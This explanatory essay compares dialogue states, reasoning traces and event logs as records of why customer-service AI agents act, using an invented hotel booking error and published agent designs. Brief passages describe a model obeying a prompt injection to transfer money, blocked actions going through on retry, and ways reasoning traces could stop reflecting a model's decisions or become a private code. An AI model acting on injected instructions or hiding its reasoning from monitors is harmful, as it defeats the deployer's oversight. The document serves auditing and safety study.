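# Records of Why Conversational AI Agents Act: Dialogue State, Reasoning Traces and Event Logs

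## What a record of an agent's reasons must show

A conversational AI agent is a program that talks with people in ordinary language and carries out tasks for them, such as booking a room or refunding a payment. Most now run on a large language model, which generates text and can also send requests to other software. The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent for its customers and is responsible for it, usually did not build the model. When the agent does something wrong, the deployer has to find out why using only the records that the system kept. Engineers and auditors disagree about what those records should be.

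### One booking, three records

In an invented case, a customer asks a travel company's agent for a double room in Leeds on Friday 20 March. The agent searches and offers the Mill Hotel. The customer accepts the hotel but changes the night to Saturday. The agent books the Mill Hotel for Friday and confirms the booking without repeating the date. The customer arrives on Saturday and has no room.

Depending on how the company built its agent, up to three records of this exchange could exist. One is a dialogue state, the written set of what the user currently wants, the details given so far and the progress through the task. After the customer's last message it might look like this:

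```
intent:     book hotel
city:       Leeds
hotel:      Mill Hotel
check-in:   Saturday 21 March
nights:     1
progress:   offer accepted, ready to book
```

Another is a reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts, which many papers call its chain of thought:

```
The customer accepts the Mill Hotel for one night. The price is
the one I quoted. I have everything I need, so I will book now.
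```

And there may be an event log, the ordered record of messages, requests to other systems, results and confirmations. The sample records in Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give each entry a time, a tool and the exact values sent to it, and the hotel log can follow the same pattern:

```
09:14:02  message received   double room, Leeds, Fri 20 March
09:14:05  tool call          search_rooms {Leeds, 2026-03-20}
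09:14:06  result             Mill Hotel, double, 95 GBP
09:14:09  message sent       offer of Mill Hotel
09:14:41  message received   hotel accepted, night now Sat 21 March
09:14:44  tool call          book_room {Mill Hotel, 2026-03-20, 1 night}
09:14:45  result             confirmed, reference H-4471
09:14:48  message sent       booking complete
```

The dialogue state shows the deployer that some part of the software registered the change to Saturday. This suggests that the fault lies somewhere between the state update and the booking, but the state doesn't show how Friday got into the request. The reasoning trace includes a reason for booking at once instead of asking another question, but it contains no date, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent missed the change.

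The event log shows that the error occurred at 09:14:44. It also shows that the agent never searched for rooms on Saturday and never read the date back. If the company requires its agents to confirm dates before booking, the log is enough to establish a breach. It does not show why the error happened. The agent may have missed the change, or it may have registered the change and then reused the values from its earlier search.

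Errors of this kind are quite plausible in current systems. Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight language models in *Lost with a Map* and found that after a user changes a value, the old one still influences what the model does.

### The classical order of work

Much of the vocabulary is older than language models. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces it to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program that treated each task as a form with blanks to fill. An intent is the label for what the user wants done, such as "book hotel". A slot is a named field the task needs, together with the value the user gave. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a system receives the request "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday" and extracts the intent of showing flights and four slots for the origin city, destination, date and time of day.

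*A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes the usual sequence, in which a system understands the user's message, updates the state, chooses an action and phrases the reply. In the hotel case, the understanding step turns "Saturday instead" into a new value for the date slot. The state tracker, the component that reads the conversation and updates the dialogue state, then replaces Friday with Saturday and leaves the city and the hotel unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the state covers everything the user has asked for up to that point, not only the latest sentence. Next, the system chooses its action using an action rule, which is whatever maps the state or the history to an action, whether program code or a model. The technical literature calls this a policy. Early commercial systems used a simple one. They asked questions until every slot had a value, queried the database and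 reported the result. Finally, the system puts its reply into words.

A more careful action rule also specifies when the system should check its understanding. Jurafsky and Martin describe systems with graded confidence thresholds. At low confidence, the system rejects what it heard and says so. As confidence rises, it first asks outright ("Is that correct?"), then confirms in passing while asking for something else, and at very high confidence doesn't confirm at all. Asking outright lets the user correct a mistake by saying no, but makes the conversation slower and more awkward. It would have helped the hotel customer only if the question and the booking request drew on the same date; otherwise, the agent could ask about Saturday, get a yes and still book Friday.

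Designers can also fix the order of steps in advance with a flow, a graph of steps and conditions that determines which actions may follow which. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes an early form as rigid and prone to error. In that form, each node was a question from the system and each link was a possible answer. A flow for hotel bookings might lead to the booking step only from a step in which the customer has confirmed the date.

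An agent acts on the world by issuing a tool call, a structured request to an outside system such as a hotel database. The call's parameters are slots under another name, because the request needs particular values before it can work. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests whether agents can obtain these values. A simulated user holds back details such as the city or the month, and the agent has to ask for them before it can call the right service with the right parameters.

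An agent no longer has to go through the four steps. As Dokme and Heck point out, a language model can read the whole conversation and emit the tool call directly, without recording a dialogue state anywhere. Designers of spoken agents still talk of state and policy, according to *Voice Agents* (2026). Some designers also still build on explicit states. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from the claim that an agent's next move depends on only a few facts, which simple rules can extract from the messages.

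A company may also use an intermediate arrangement, in which the language model acts from the full conversation and a state tracker runs alongside it to produce a readable record. The model's actions then do not depend on the dialogue state. In the hotel case, the tracker can record Saturday while the model books Friday, and no part of the system will detect the conflict.

### What happened, what the agent took to be true, and why it acted

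A complaint about the booking tends to mix three questions: what happened, what the agent treated as true, and why it chose this action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction for people, between a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason, which guides the person who acts. The two can differ when someone acts on a false belief, as Othello does in the entry's example. The customer's change of mind was a normative reason to book Saturday, but something else guided the agent.

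This distinction does not require software to have beliefs, because what the agent "took to be true" can mean the date that its processing treated as current when it composed the tool call. If that date was Friday, the booking was reasonable given a wrong premise, and the company should look at how the agent handles corrections. If it was Saturday, the premise was right but the wrong date was entered in the request, which calls for a different repair. Neither date explains why the agent booked at that moment instead of searching again or asking.

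Auditors often start with questions other than why the agent acted. In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an auditor asks what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance can sometimes be decided without knowing the agent's reasons. The hotel log, for example, contains no confirmation, so if the rule required one, the agent broke it. That may be enough to decide a refund, but a company that wants to know whether its next thousand bookings are at risk needs more. *Auditable Agents* argues that ordinary execution records capture what each step did but not what it relied on, which an investigator then has to infer.

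### Four tests of a record

A record is accurate if its contents match the conversation and the events that it describes. A dialogue state with Friday in it would be inaccurate, because the customer wanted Saturday. A record can be in the correct format and still be inaccurate. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each with one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were blank. Brandes planted these defects, so the results don't measure how often real records go wrong, but any format check has the same limitation. "Friday 20 March" is a valid entry in a date field, and someone has to check what the customer wrote to find out that it is false.

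A record is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the action. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls this explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from decision accuracy. A system's explanation may or may not describe how it reached a decision, regardless of whether the decision was correct.

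In the hotel case, the dialogue state can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the state tracker misses the customer's change from Friday to Saturday, and program code books whatever date the state contains. The state is then inaccurate about what the customer wants, but it faithfully records why the agent booked Friday. This makes it very useful to the deployer, who can trace the error to the tracker. Now suppose the state correctly contains Saturday, as printed above, but the model booked from the conversation without consulting it. The state is accurate but doesn't explain the booking. A deployer who mistakes it for the agent's reason will probably look for a fault in the booking system.

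Replay might show which of these situations holds, though reading the record more closely will not. In a replay, the deployer runs the agent again from a saved point, with or without a change, to see whether the action recurs. If someone writes Sunday into the state and the agent still books Friday in repeated runs, the state did not determine the date.

The timing of a record also bears on its faithfulness. After the complaint, the company could ask the agent why it booked Friday, and a language model will readily answer. Brandes observes that a record written after the decision may be true, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. A similar worry underlies the rule in American administrative law that courts review a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, which the Supreme Court restated in 2020. Brandes uses "fidelity" for a record that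 is true about the decision, including the grounds on which the decider actually took it. For agents, it is useful to distinguish whether a record is true from whether it gives those actual grounds, because readers can easily mistake a true statement about the customer for the cause of the decision.

A record is complete if it omits nothing that changed the action. Suppose the company's standing instructions to the model include a line about filling unsold Friday rooms, and that line decided the booking. The line doesn't appear in the reasoning trace above. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and every reason in it could have contributed to the booking, but the trace would still be incomplete. Event logs can be incomplete in a more obvious way. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the returned data. A hotel log that read only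 "book_room called, confirmed" would be accurate but wouldn't help with the complaint. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a record format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the rule was followed, however many events the record contains.

Auditors call a log "complete" if it includes every event. The test here is stricter, because a log could contain every message and tool call and still omit an influence that arose inside the model.

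Finally, someone other than a record's maker should be able to check it. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm's agent keeps a signed log of the emails it sends. The signature verifies and the log lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four from the same account. A signature can show that the entries in a log are unaltered since signing, but not that the log is complete. Zhao also cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log from outside that software exposed all 28.

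The hotel booking has an outside record that is easy to find: the hotel's own entry for Friday 20 March, which the travel company did not write. *Notarized Agents* (2026) calls for this type of evidence, from a party that was present at the action and is structurally separate from the agent. The hotel can confirm that a request for Friday arrived, but not why the agent made it.

Zhao proves a precise form of this limit for claims about compliance. If two possible histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, any sound rule that reads only those records must return "undecidable". The argument also applies to reasons. An agent that overlooked the change to Saturday could leave the same entries at the travel company and the hotel as one that registered the change and then reused the old search values. An investigator with only those entries can prove to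 anyone that the booking was wrong, but cannot tell which error caused it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore advises asking which property a piece of evidence supports, and under which assumptions about trust, before calling it verifiable.

### Three positions

A deployer could keep all three records of the hotel booking, so the dispute is about which one should count as the account of why the agent acted. Some favor an explicit dialogue state that is updated at every turn, with an action rule that uses it to determine what the agent does. Others favor the model's written reasoning. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), for example, proposes an audit trail that stores the reasoning chain along with each tool call and its parameters. A third view is that the deployer should log events and check them against the required procedure, regardless of what happened inside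 the model.

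## The case for an explicit dialogue state that determines the action

The argument for an explicit dialogue state starts from an ordinary property of computer programs: the same code, given the same input, produces the same output. Write s_t for the dialogue state after turn t, and u_t for everything that arrived in that turn, including the user's message and any results from outside systems. The agent then works in two steps:

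```
s_t = update(s_{t-1}, u_t)
a_t = rule(s_t)
```

The state tracker carries out the first step, and the action rule carries out the second to give the action, a_t. If the rule is code that reads only the state, the deployer can derive the action from the saved state and the rule's version number. On this view, these two records are the reason for the action. Running the rule on the saved state gives the same action every time, so the deployer doesn't have to interpret anything a model wrote.

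The requirement that the rule read only the dialogue state is hard to meet. If the rule also uses the clock, a random number or a live price, the same state can lead to different actions unless the software first copies those values into the state.

### Replaying the hotel booking

Suppose the travel company had written its action rule as code, and version 12 was running on the day of the booking:

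```
version 12
1. if city, check-in or nights is empty:  ask for the missing value
2. if hotel is empty:                     search and make an offer
3. if progress is "ready to book":        book_room {hotel, check-in, nights}
```

If the saved state has Saturday 21 March as the check-in date but the event log shows a request for Friday, the two records conflict. The state determines the action, so version 12 would have requested Saturday. The company therefore knows that a different version was running or that another component supplied the date.

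Now suppose instead that the tracker missed the customer's correction and the saved state still had Friday. Replaying the rule reproduces the wrong booking. The company can then edit the saved state, one field at a time, and run the rule again:

| Change to the saved state | Action under version 12 |
|---|---|
| None | Book the Mill Hotel for Friday |
| Check-in becomes Saturday | Book the Mill Hotel for Saturday |
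| Nights becomes empty | Ask how many nights |
| City becomes York | Book the Mill Hotel for Friday |

A slot made a difference to the action if changing its value to some other value, with the rest of the state unchanged, would have changed the action. By this definition, the check-in date made a difference but the city did not. If the tracker had recorded Saturday, the agent would have requested the right night.

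The table also shows two faults that nobody has complained about yet. After a change of date, version 12 books without searching for rooms on the new night. It would also book a hotel in Leeds for a customer who had switched to York. The company can correct the rule, run the new version over the saved states of earlier bookings and list the bookings where the action changes. The list shows how many customers were affected, which an explanation of a single booking could not.

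Changing one slot at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a rule refuses refunds if the fare is non-refundable or if departure is less than a day away, and both are true for a customer. Changing either value alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to matter. The company has to change both together to see the effect, which only requires more runs if the rule is in code.

None of this explains why the tracker left Friday in the state. If a language model does the tracking, no readable code produces the update, and a second run may give a different result. But the remaining question is much smaller, because it concerns one message and one field, which an investigator can compare by eye.

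### From forms to commands

The idea that the state should drive the action is as old as GUS, the 1977 travel planner. GUS attached small procedures to the blanks in its forms, so that filling a blank could trigger the next step. Around 2000, researchers generalised this into the information-state approach, in which the state could include not only slot values but also what both parties had agreed and which questions were still open. Update rules, each with a condition and an effect, changed the state. For example, when the latest message answered an open question, a rule might store the answer and close the question. A list of the rules that had fired was a kind of record of why the system acted.

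Speech recognition was poor at the time, and a single state could not represent doubt about what the caller had said, so researchers introduced belief states, which assign a probability to each possible state. On a noisy phone call, the system might give Saturday 0.7 and Friday 0.3, and its action rule could then have it ask again. Researchers trained many of these rules on simulated conversations. Software can still replay a trained rule if the system saved the probabilities, but a person can't read the rule to find the line that led to the booking.

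Commercial platforms used a simpler design, described in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), in which a classifier assigns each message to one intent from a fixed list and the rest of the system reacts to that label. Such a system becomes hard to maintain and debug once the list reaches several hundred intents. It also fits badly with the way people talk, because the classifier usually assigns a message to the same intent whatever came before it, even though "I lost my wallet" could call for blocking a card or for replacing one.

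### Designs in which code acts on the state

Bocklisch and colleagues work at Rasa, which makes software for building these assistants, and the replacement they describe, CALM, is Rasa's product. One of CALM's stated design goals is to let a developer explain at any moment why the system responded as it did.

In CALM, a language model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into short commands, typically one to three. Code checks the commands and applies them to the state, then runs the current flow until it needs more input from the user. A minimal flow for a money transfer collects the recipient, collects the amount and starts the transfer. If a customer in the middle of a transfer writes that she meant $45 and also wants to know her balance, the model issues one command that sets the amount to 45 and another that starts the balance flow. Code places the new flow on top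 of a stack, completes it and returns to the transfer.

The model can fill slots and start flows, but it cannot directly edit or remove a flow that is already on the stack. According to Bocklisch and colleagues, this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic through prompt injection, meaning text written to make a model abandon its instructions. The claim holds for the steps of the flow but not for the values in it, because a user who persuades the model to fill a slot with a false value can make the flow act on that value.

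*ADL* (2025), which presents another language for building chatbots, also describes CALM as strictly following predefined logic, with flows, responses and states that the developer has to define explicitly. The saved stack and slots therefore explain what a flow did, but not the model's commands, because the model works from the whole transcript and CALM uses the explicit state only to track progress within a task.

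CoDial takes the flow itself as its starting point. A designer draws a graph whose nodes request information, call an outside system or inform the user. Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *CoDial*, then have a language model translate the graph into a program in Colang, a language for constraining chatbots. When a message arrives, the program goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It checks for requests that can come at any time, such as a greeting.
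2. For every slot, it asks a model to extract the current value from the whole conversation.
3. If a value has changed, it clears the stored results of steps that depended on the old one.
4. It works through nested if/else statements to find the next action. Where the designer has put a condition in ordinary language on a link, a model judges whether the condition holds.
5. If no statement yields an action, a model picks one from the full list.

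The third step would fix one of the faults in version 12. If the designer had linked the room search to the check-in date, the change to Saturday would have cleared the search result, and the agent would have had to search again before booking.

LangGraph is a general framework that leaves more of these choices to the developer. An agent is a graph of small functions that share one state with named fields, and routing functions read the state and return the name of the next step. In *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) build an assistant that answers questions about company policy, such as whether a firm can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. Its routing function checks whether the risk level is high or someone has asked for a review. If either is true, the agent pauses for a human decision; otherwise it completes the answer. A developer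 can test that function on an invented state without calling a model.

LangGraph can also save the state at checkpoints, so that a paused run can resume and an investigator has the s_t needed for replay. Checkpoints kept in memory are enough for a test on a laptop, but they disappear when the process restarts, so a deployer has to store them in a database. Pearson and colleagues also advise developers to keep the values that decide the route in the state instead of relying on a model's prose. Their guide consists of worked examples and contains no performance measurements.

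### When code picks the step but a model writes the call

The available experiments suggest that a readable record does not make an agent worse at its job, although most of the researchers tested systems that they or their employers had built.

Several of the experiments use τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. Both give an agent a customer-service job, a written company policy, tools that read or change accounts, and a simulated customer. τ²-bench includes airline, retail and telecom tasks. In telecom, only the customer can carry out some of the necessary steps, such as restarting a phone. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and its replies meet the stated requirements.

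*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework built at the bank BMO, which is evaluating it in an internal pilot. Before any case arrives, a language model helps divide the written policy into small tasks and arrange them in a graph, which is then reviewed and stays fixed. Each task comes with only the policy text it needs, a limited set of tools and a required format for the result. A model works on one task at a time. Code checks the result, stores the findings in a shared memory and determines what happens next by following the graph's link for that outcome.

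They compared this with a single agent that received the whole policy and managed the procedure itself, using the same model in both systems. STAGE did better in all 18 pairings of model and task set. The share of cases solved in all three attempts rose by 7.5 to 66 percentage points. On τ²-bench telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna's share rose from 32.5% to 92.5%. Two of the five task sets are BMO's own and unavailable to outsiders, but the improvement also appears on the three public ones.

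Another comparison in the same paper is more relevant to control. Luo and colleagues kept the graph and the divided policy but let the model choose the next task. The rate of success in all three attempts fell by 12 to 56 points across four tests. The models were inexpensive, and a stronger model might lose less.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) reports a similar result with older models. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations in e-commerce, loan applications and telecommunications. The prompt-only agent received the entire procedure in its instructions as if-then statements. The flow-controlled agent received one step at a time, and after each tool call, code evaluated an expression such as "riskLevel == 'acceptable'" to select the next step. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, superfluous or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the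 share of correct values in the calls. With GPT-4o, the prompt-only agent averaged 0.564 and the flow-controlled agent 0.717. GPT-4o-mini with flow control averaged 0.649, higher than GPT-4o without it.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from conversations in which something went wrong:

| Situation (GPT-4o) | Prompt only | Flow-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| All details available, all tools working | 0.871 | 0.873 |
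| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The paper comes from Observe.AI, which runs the flow-controlled design in client contact centres on more than 6,000 calls a day. The score also favours that design, because it measures adherence to a graph that only one of the two agents ran on. Even so, carrying on after a failed credit check is a mistake by any standard.

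In both STAGE and JourneyBench, code decides which step comes next, but a model still writes the tool call within that step. Balaji and colleagues found calls in which the model had used an example value from the tool's description instead of the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 where the customer had given 720. The flow-controlled agent also made this error, though less often. Such an agent could reach the booking step correctly and then book Friday by mistake. Its saved state would explain why it was booking, but not why it chose that night. For the state to determine the date as well, the developer has to let code copy the date from the slot into the call.

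### State that a model only reads

In a third group of designs, the agent keeps a careful written state, and a model uses it to decide what to do. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the usual agent, a_t = π(H_t), which acts from the dialogue history H_t, with one that has an explicit state. In the paper's system, one model records the customer's intent, the constraints, the missing information and the progress so far. A second model reads this state and proposes the next action, and a third reviews any action that would change an account.

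Without the reviewer, the written state raised average task success from 41.2% to 50.0% in τ²-bench retail and from 35.2% to 39.3% in airline. The precision of the account changes the agent made stayed roughly the same. So the state influences what the agent does on average, but it isn't necessarily the reason for any particular booking. The second model can still draw on the conversation, so it may book Friday even when the state contains Saturday.

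In a direct comparison, Shayanfar and colleagues replaced the code that chose CoDial's actions with a model that received the same extracted slots and a simplified flow. Agreement with the actions of trained human operators fell from 58.5 to 47.4 on F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing actions. Code made better use of the state than the model did, at least with GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

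*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) is harder to classify. It converts a company's policy into a graph and adds a second model, the verifier, to monitor the agent. After each user message, the verifier matches the customer's open requests with the saved ones and moves each request through the graph from its last position, stopping at the first requirement that the conversation doesn't yet meet. Code checks the verifier's output for steps that don't exist and tools that aren't available, and saves the new positions. The agent then receives a message with the next step to take.

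This worked well on τ²-bench with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The share of tasks solved in all four of four attempts rose from 0.19 to 0.61 in telecom and from 0.46 to 0.62 in airline. In retail it rose from 0.60 to 0.61, which could be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues removed the verifier and put the graph in the acting model's own instructions, most of the benefit disappeared. In retail, the agent then scored 0.350, compared with 0.575 without the graph.

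In PolicyGuide, code stores the state, but most of what the acting model receives from it is advice. The software blocks the first account change that the saved state doesn't permit and prompts the verifier to respond. It then allows further attempts until the customer writes again. In a stress test, Kang and colleagues forced an immediate second attempt in 13 saved situations, and all 13 went through. A deployer could therefore find that a refund was issued even though the saved state forbade it.

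The designs differ in who does what, and this determines how much the saved state can explain:

| Design | Who updates the state | Who chooses the next step | Who writes the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Model issues commands, code applies them | Code | Code |
| CoDial | Model extracts each slot | Code, with a model judging some conditions | Code |
| STAGE | Model returns a result, code stores it | Code, from the model's result | Model |
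| JourneyBench, flow-controlled | Code, from tool results | Code | Model |
| PolicyGuide | Verifier model, code stores it | Acting model, with advice | Acting model |
| NOD | Model | Another model | The same other model |

### Conditions written in ordinary language

The main objection to this position, which applies even to CALM and CoDial, is that the log does not explain why a model judged a condition to be met. Suppose the travel company's flow permits a booking only if "the customer has clearly accepted the offer". The customer writes, "Hotel looks fine, Saturday would be better." A model judges the condition met, and the code proceeds to the booking step. The log records that judgement and the branch the program took. If the judgement was wrong, the company cannot learn from the log why the model took the message for a clear acceptance.

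The same difficulty arises when a model fills a slot. In one CALM example, the assistant asks whether the customer is travelling in economy class, the customer answers "sadly", and the model sets the slot to true. That is surely right, but the saved state contains only the value. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that even when a run of STAGE follows only permitted links, it can rest on a wrong interpretation within a task.

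Defenders of explicit state can answer that the unexplained judgement is now small, a yes or no about a particular sentence. The software can save the exact condition, the text the model received, the model's version and the answer. The company can put the same question to the model a hundred times. It can also have staff label which of several hundred customer replies accept an offer, measure how often the model agrees, then reword the condition and measure again. Because code takes over after the judgement, the company can compute what the agent would have done if the answer had been no.

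Some evidence suggests that narrowing what the model has to judge helps. When Luo and colleagues gave every task in STAGE the full policy instead of the relevant part, the rate of success in all three attempts fell by 22.5 to 74 points, with the graph unchanged. A narrow judgement with a measured error rate seems good enough for a deployer who wants to locate a fault and estimate how often it will recur. It does less for a customer who wants to know why the model misread her message, because an error rate over several hundred replies doesn't explain a particular mistake.

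PolicyGuide goes further and collects an explanation for each judgement. Its verifier must write out its reasoning before it gives a result. For every step, it quotes the requirement, cites the evidence and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. An investigator can compare the cited evidence with the conversation. But the explanation is again text from a language model, so someone still has to establish whether the judgement depended on it.

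### Authoring, and requests that no flow foresaw

Someone has to write the flows, and few published figures show how much work this takes. The PolicyGuide graphs for τ²-bench have between 104 and 158 nodes. A model generated them, and the researchers checked them by hand against the policies. Balaji and colleagues had a model draft ten procedures in less than an hour, and they estimate that writing comparable ones by hand would have taken weeks. Five contact-centre workers reviewed the drafts, and only four of the ten passed unanimously. CoDial's F1 was 51.9 with flows taken directly from the benchmark and 58.5 after manual changes.

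Luo and colleagues did not measure how much work it took to write, check or update their graphs. They warn that a mistake in the graph makes the system systematically enforce the wrong procedure. Replay would at least make such a mistake easy to find, as it did with version 12.

Running costs depend heavily on the design. PolicyGuide's verifier adds between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation and makes it take more than five times as long. CoDial cost an average of $1.63 per thousand dialogues with a small open model, though on simpler tasks. Pearson and colleagues advise against building a graph for an agent that only answers questions with a single tool call. An agent that moves money or changes bookings, however, meets several of their criteria for a graph, including the need to show afterwards which branch ran.

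Customers also ask for things that the designers didn't anticipate. CALM reduces this problem because its flows list only what a task requires, not the paths a conversation might take. Built-in patterns handle corrections, interruptions and cancellations in any flow. If a customer requests a task that has no flow, CALM can answer from a knowledge base or hand the customer to a person, but it cannot improvise a procedure. Bocklisch and colleagues consider this acceptable because companies usually support a known set of tasks and want to control how each one runs.

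When no coded rule produces an action, CoDial lets a model choose one instead. In the tests by Shayanfar and colleagues, this accounted for about a quarter of all actions. Most of these were routine, such as saying goodbye or telling the user that a request was out of scope. On the others, the model's F1 against the human operators was only 38.7. For all of these turns, the saved state shows that no rule applied, and the model chose the action by reading the conversation.

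## The case for logging the model's own reasoning

When no coded rule in CoDial applies and a model picks the action, the saved state doesn't record why. Supporters of reasoning traces see this as a general weakness of dialogue states. A designer chooses the fields in advance, so the state has no place for a consideration the designer didn't foresee. A reasoning trace has no fixed fields, so the model can write down any exception, ambiguity or conflict between rules it finds.

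Suppose a hotel closes its pool, and a customer with a non-refundable booking asks for her money back. One rule in the travel company's policy forbids refunds on such bookings. Another promises a refund when a hotel withdraws a facility it advertised. The dialogue state might contain only this:

```
intent:     request refund
fare:       non-refundable
progress:   ready to decide
```

The reasoning trace might contain this:

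```
The fare is non-refundable, but the hotel has closed a pool it
advertised, and the policy promises a refund for that. The policy
does not rank the two rules. The second is more specific, so I
will refund.
```

If the agent pays the refund, the dialogue state makes it look like a mistake. The reasoning trace shows the two rules and how the agent chose between them, so the company knows which part of its policy to rewrite. The company could add a field for withdrawn facilities afterwards, but that wouldn't help with the next unexpected case.

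Traces from real models sometimes contain reasons of this sort. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, gives the example of a model that falls for a prompt injection and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A payment flow is unlikely to have a slot for instructions from a website. An event log could contain both the web page and the transfer, but an investigator would have to guess that the page led to the transfer.

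### Thought, action, observation

The practice of mixing written reasoning with tool calls goes back to ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built on a simple change to what an agent may do. An ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions, A. A ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. When it chooses a text, called a thought, nothing happens in the outside world, but the thought joins the context that the model reads before its next choice:

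```
context_{t+1} = (context_t, thought_t)
```

When the agent acts instead, the result also joins the context, as an observation. In the hotel case, the agent might note in a thought that the earlier search covered only Friday. It would then search for Saturday. If the observation showed a higher price, the agent might conclude in another thought that the customer should confirm it.

Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples in which people had typed their thoughts next to their actions. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia pages, the model answered 27.4% of questions exactly right with thoughts and 25.7% without them. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. The gains were small, but Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could inspect the traces to understand the "decision basis" of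 the model's actions.

As support, they labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs by hand. In 94% of the correct runs, the reasoning and facts in the trace were right, compared with 86% when the model reasoned without access to Wikipedia. Of the failures, 47% involved faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. The labels measure how accurate the traces were, but testing whether the model acted because of what it had written takes experiments that swap or edit the reasoning.

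*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) criticises how Yao and colleagues set up their tests. It points out that the thoughts in the worked examples guide the agent towards success, and that in a text game about household tasks each example came from the same class of problem as the test. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from hints in the examples and not from reasoning.

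Current reasoning models don't need worked examples, because their developers train them to write at length before they act or answer. The software usually stores this text in a separate thought block.

### When the text carries part of the computation

Another argument for keeping the trace is that the model may have needed it to reach its decision. Korbak and colleagues base this claim on the design of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models.

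A Transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. At the end of the pass, the model writes a token, which is a word or part of one, and the next pass takes that token in at the bottom of the stack. A result from a late layer can therefore reach an early one only through the written text. Since a single pass allows a limited number of sequential steps, the model has to write down intermediate results during a longer calculation and read them back. The text serves as working memory, like the figures someone jots down during long division.

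Korbak and colleagues conclude, subject to several conditions, that a Transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes. They call this the externalized reasoning property.

A model needs to write out its reasoning only when a task requires a long enough chain of steps. On easier tasks, it may still do so, but only because it tends to. This tendency is called a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, and is not considered generally robust. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) adds that models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to, which gives the propensity some support.

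The words must also keep their ordinary meanings. A model could in principle use them as a private code, though training on human text makes this unlikely at present. Even when both conditions hold, the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and the part that determined the model's decision could be elsewhere.

Copying a date from the customer's last message into a booking request takes very few steps, so a model could do it, or fail to do it, without writing anything about the date. The argument from necessity therefore doesn't cover the Mill Hotel booking. It applies better to an agent that has to work out a refund across three flights with different fare rules. A deployer could reasonably trust the trace of such a calculation more than a trace that accompanies a simple choice, although nobody has established exactly how many steps a given model can manage without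 writing them down.

Korbak and colleagues also have a less demanding use in mind, in which software reads traces and flags signs of misbehaviour. This can be worthwhile even if it misses many cases, and they say the trace need not represent the whole reasoning process. But a deployer explaining a particular booking needs the trace to contain the reason for that booking.

Changes in how developers build models could make the models' reasoning even less open than it is now. If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write text that looks right but reflects its decisions less well. Rewarding only the final answer reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because the same model weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. New architectures could also keep intermediate results as numbers instead of writing them out. *Reward Misspecification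 Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds two more risks, which are badly specified rewards and developers accidentally passing the reasoning to the system that grades the answers.

A deployer could watch for such changes when its supplier releases a new model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score existing traces for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow the text and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The scores don't account for a model that behaves strategically, and a trace can score well on both without having caused the action.

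### Explanations that come after the answer

Text can serve as working memory only if the model writes it before the decision. In customer conversations, models often do the opposite. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, gave eight language models the same travel problems both as isolated tasks and inside a conversation with an assistant. The problems included calculating hotel prices, finding the last train before sunset and planning a short walking route. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated tasks and substantially lower in conversation.

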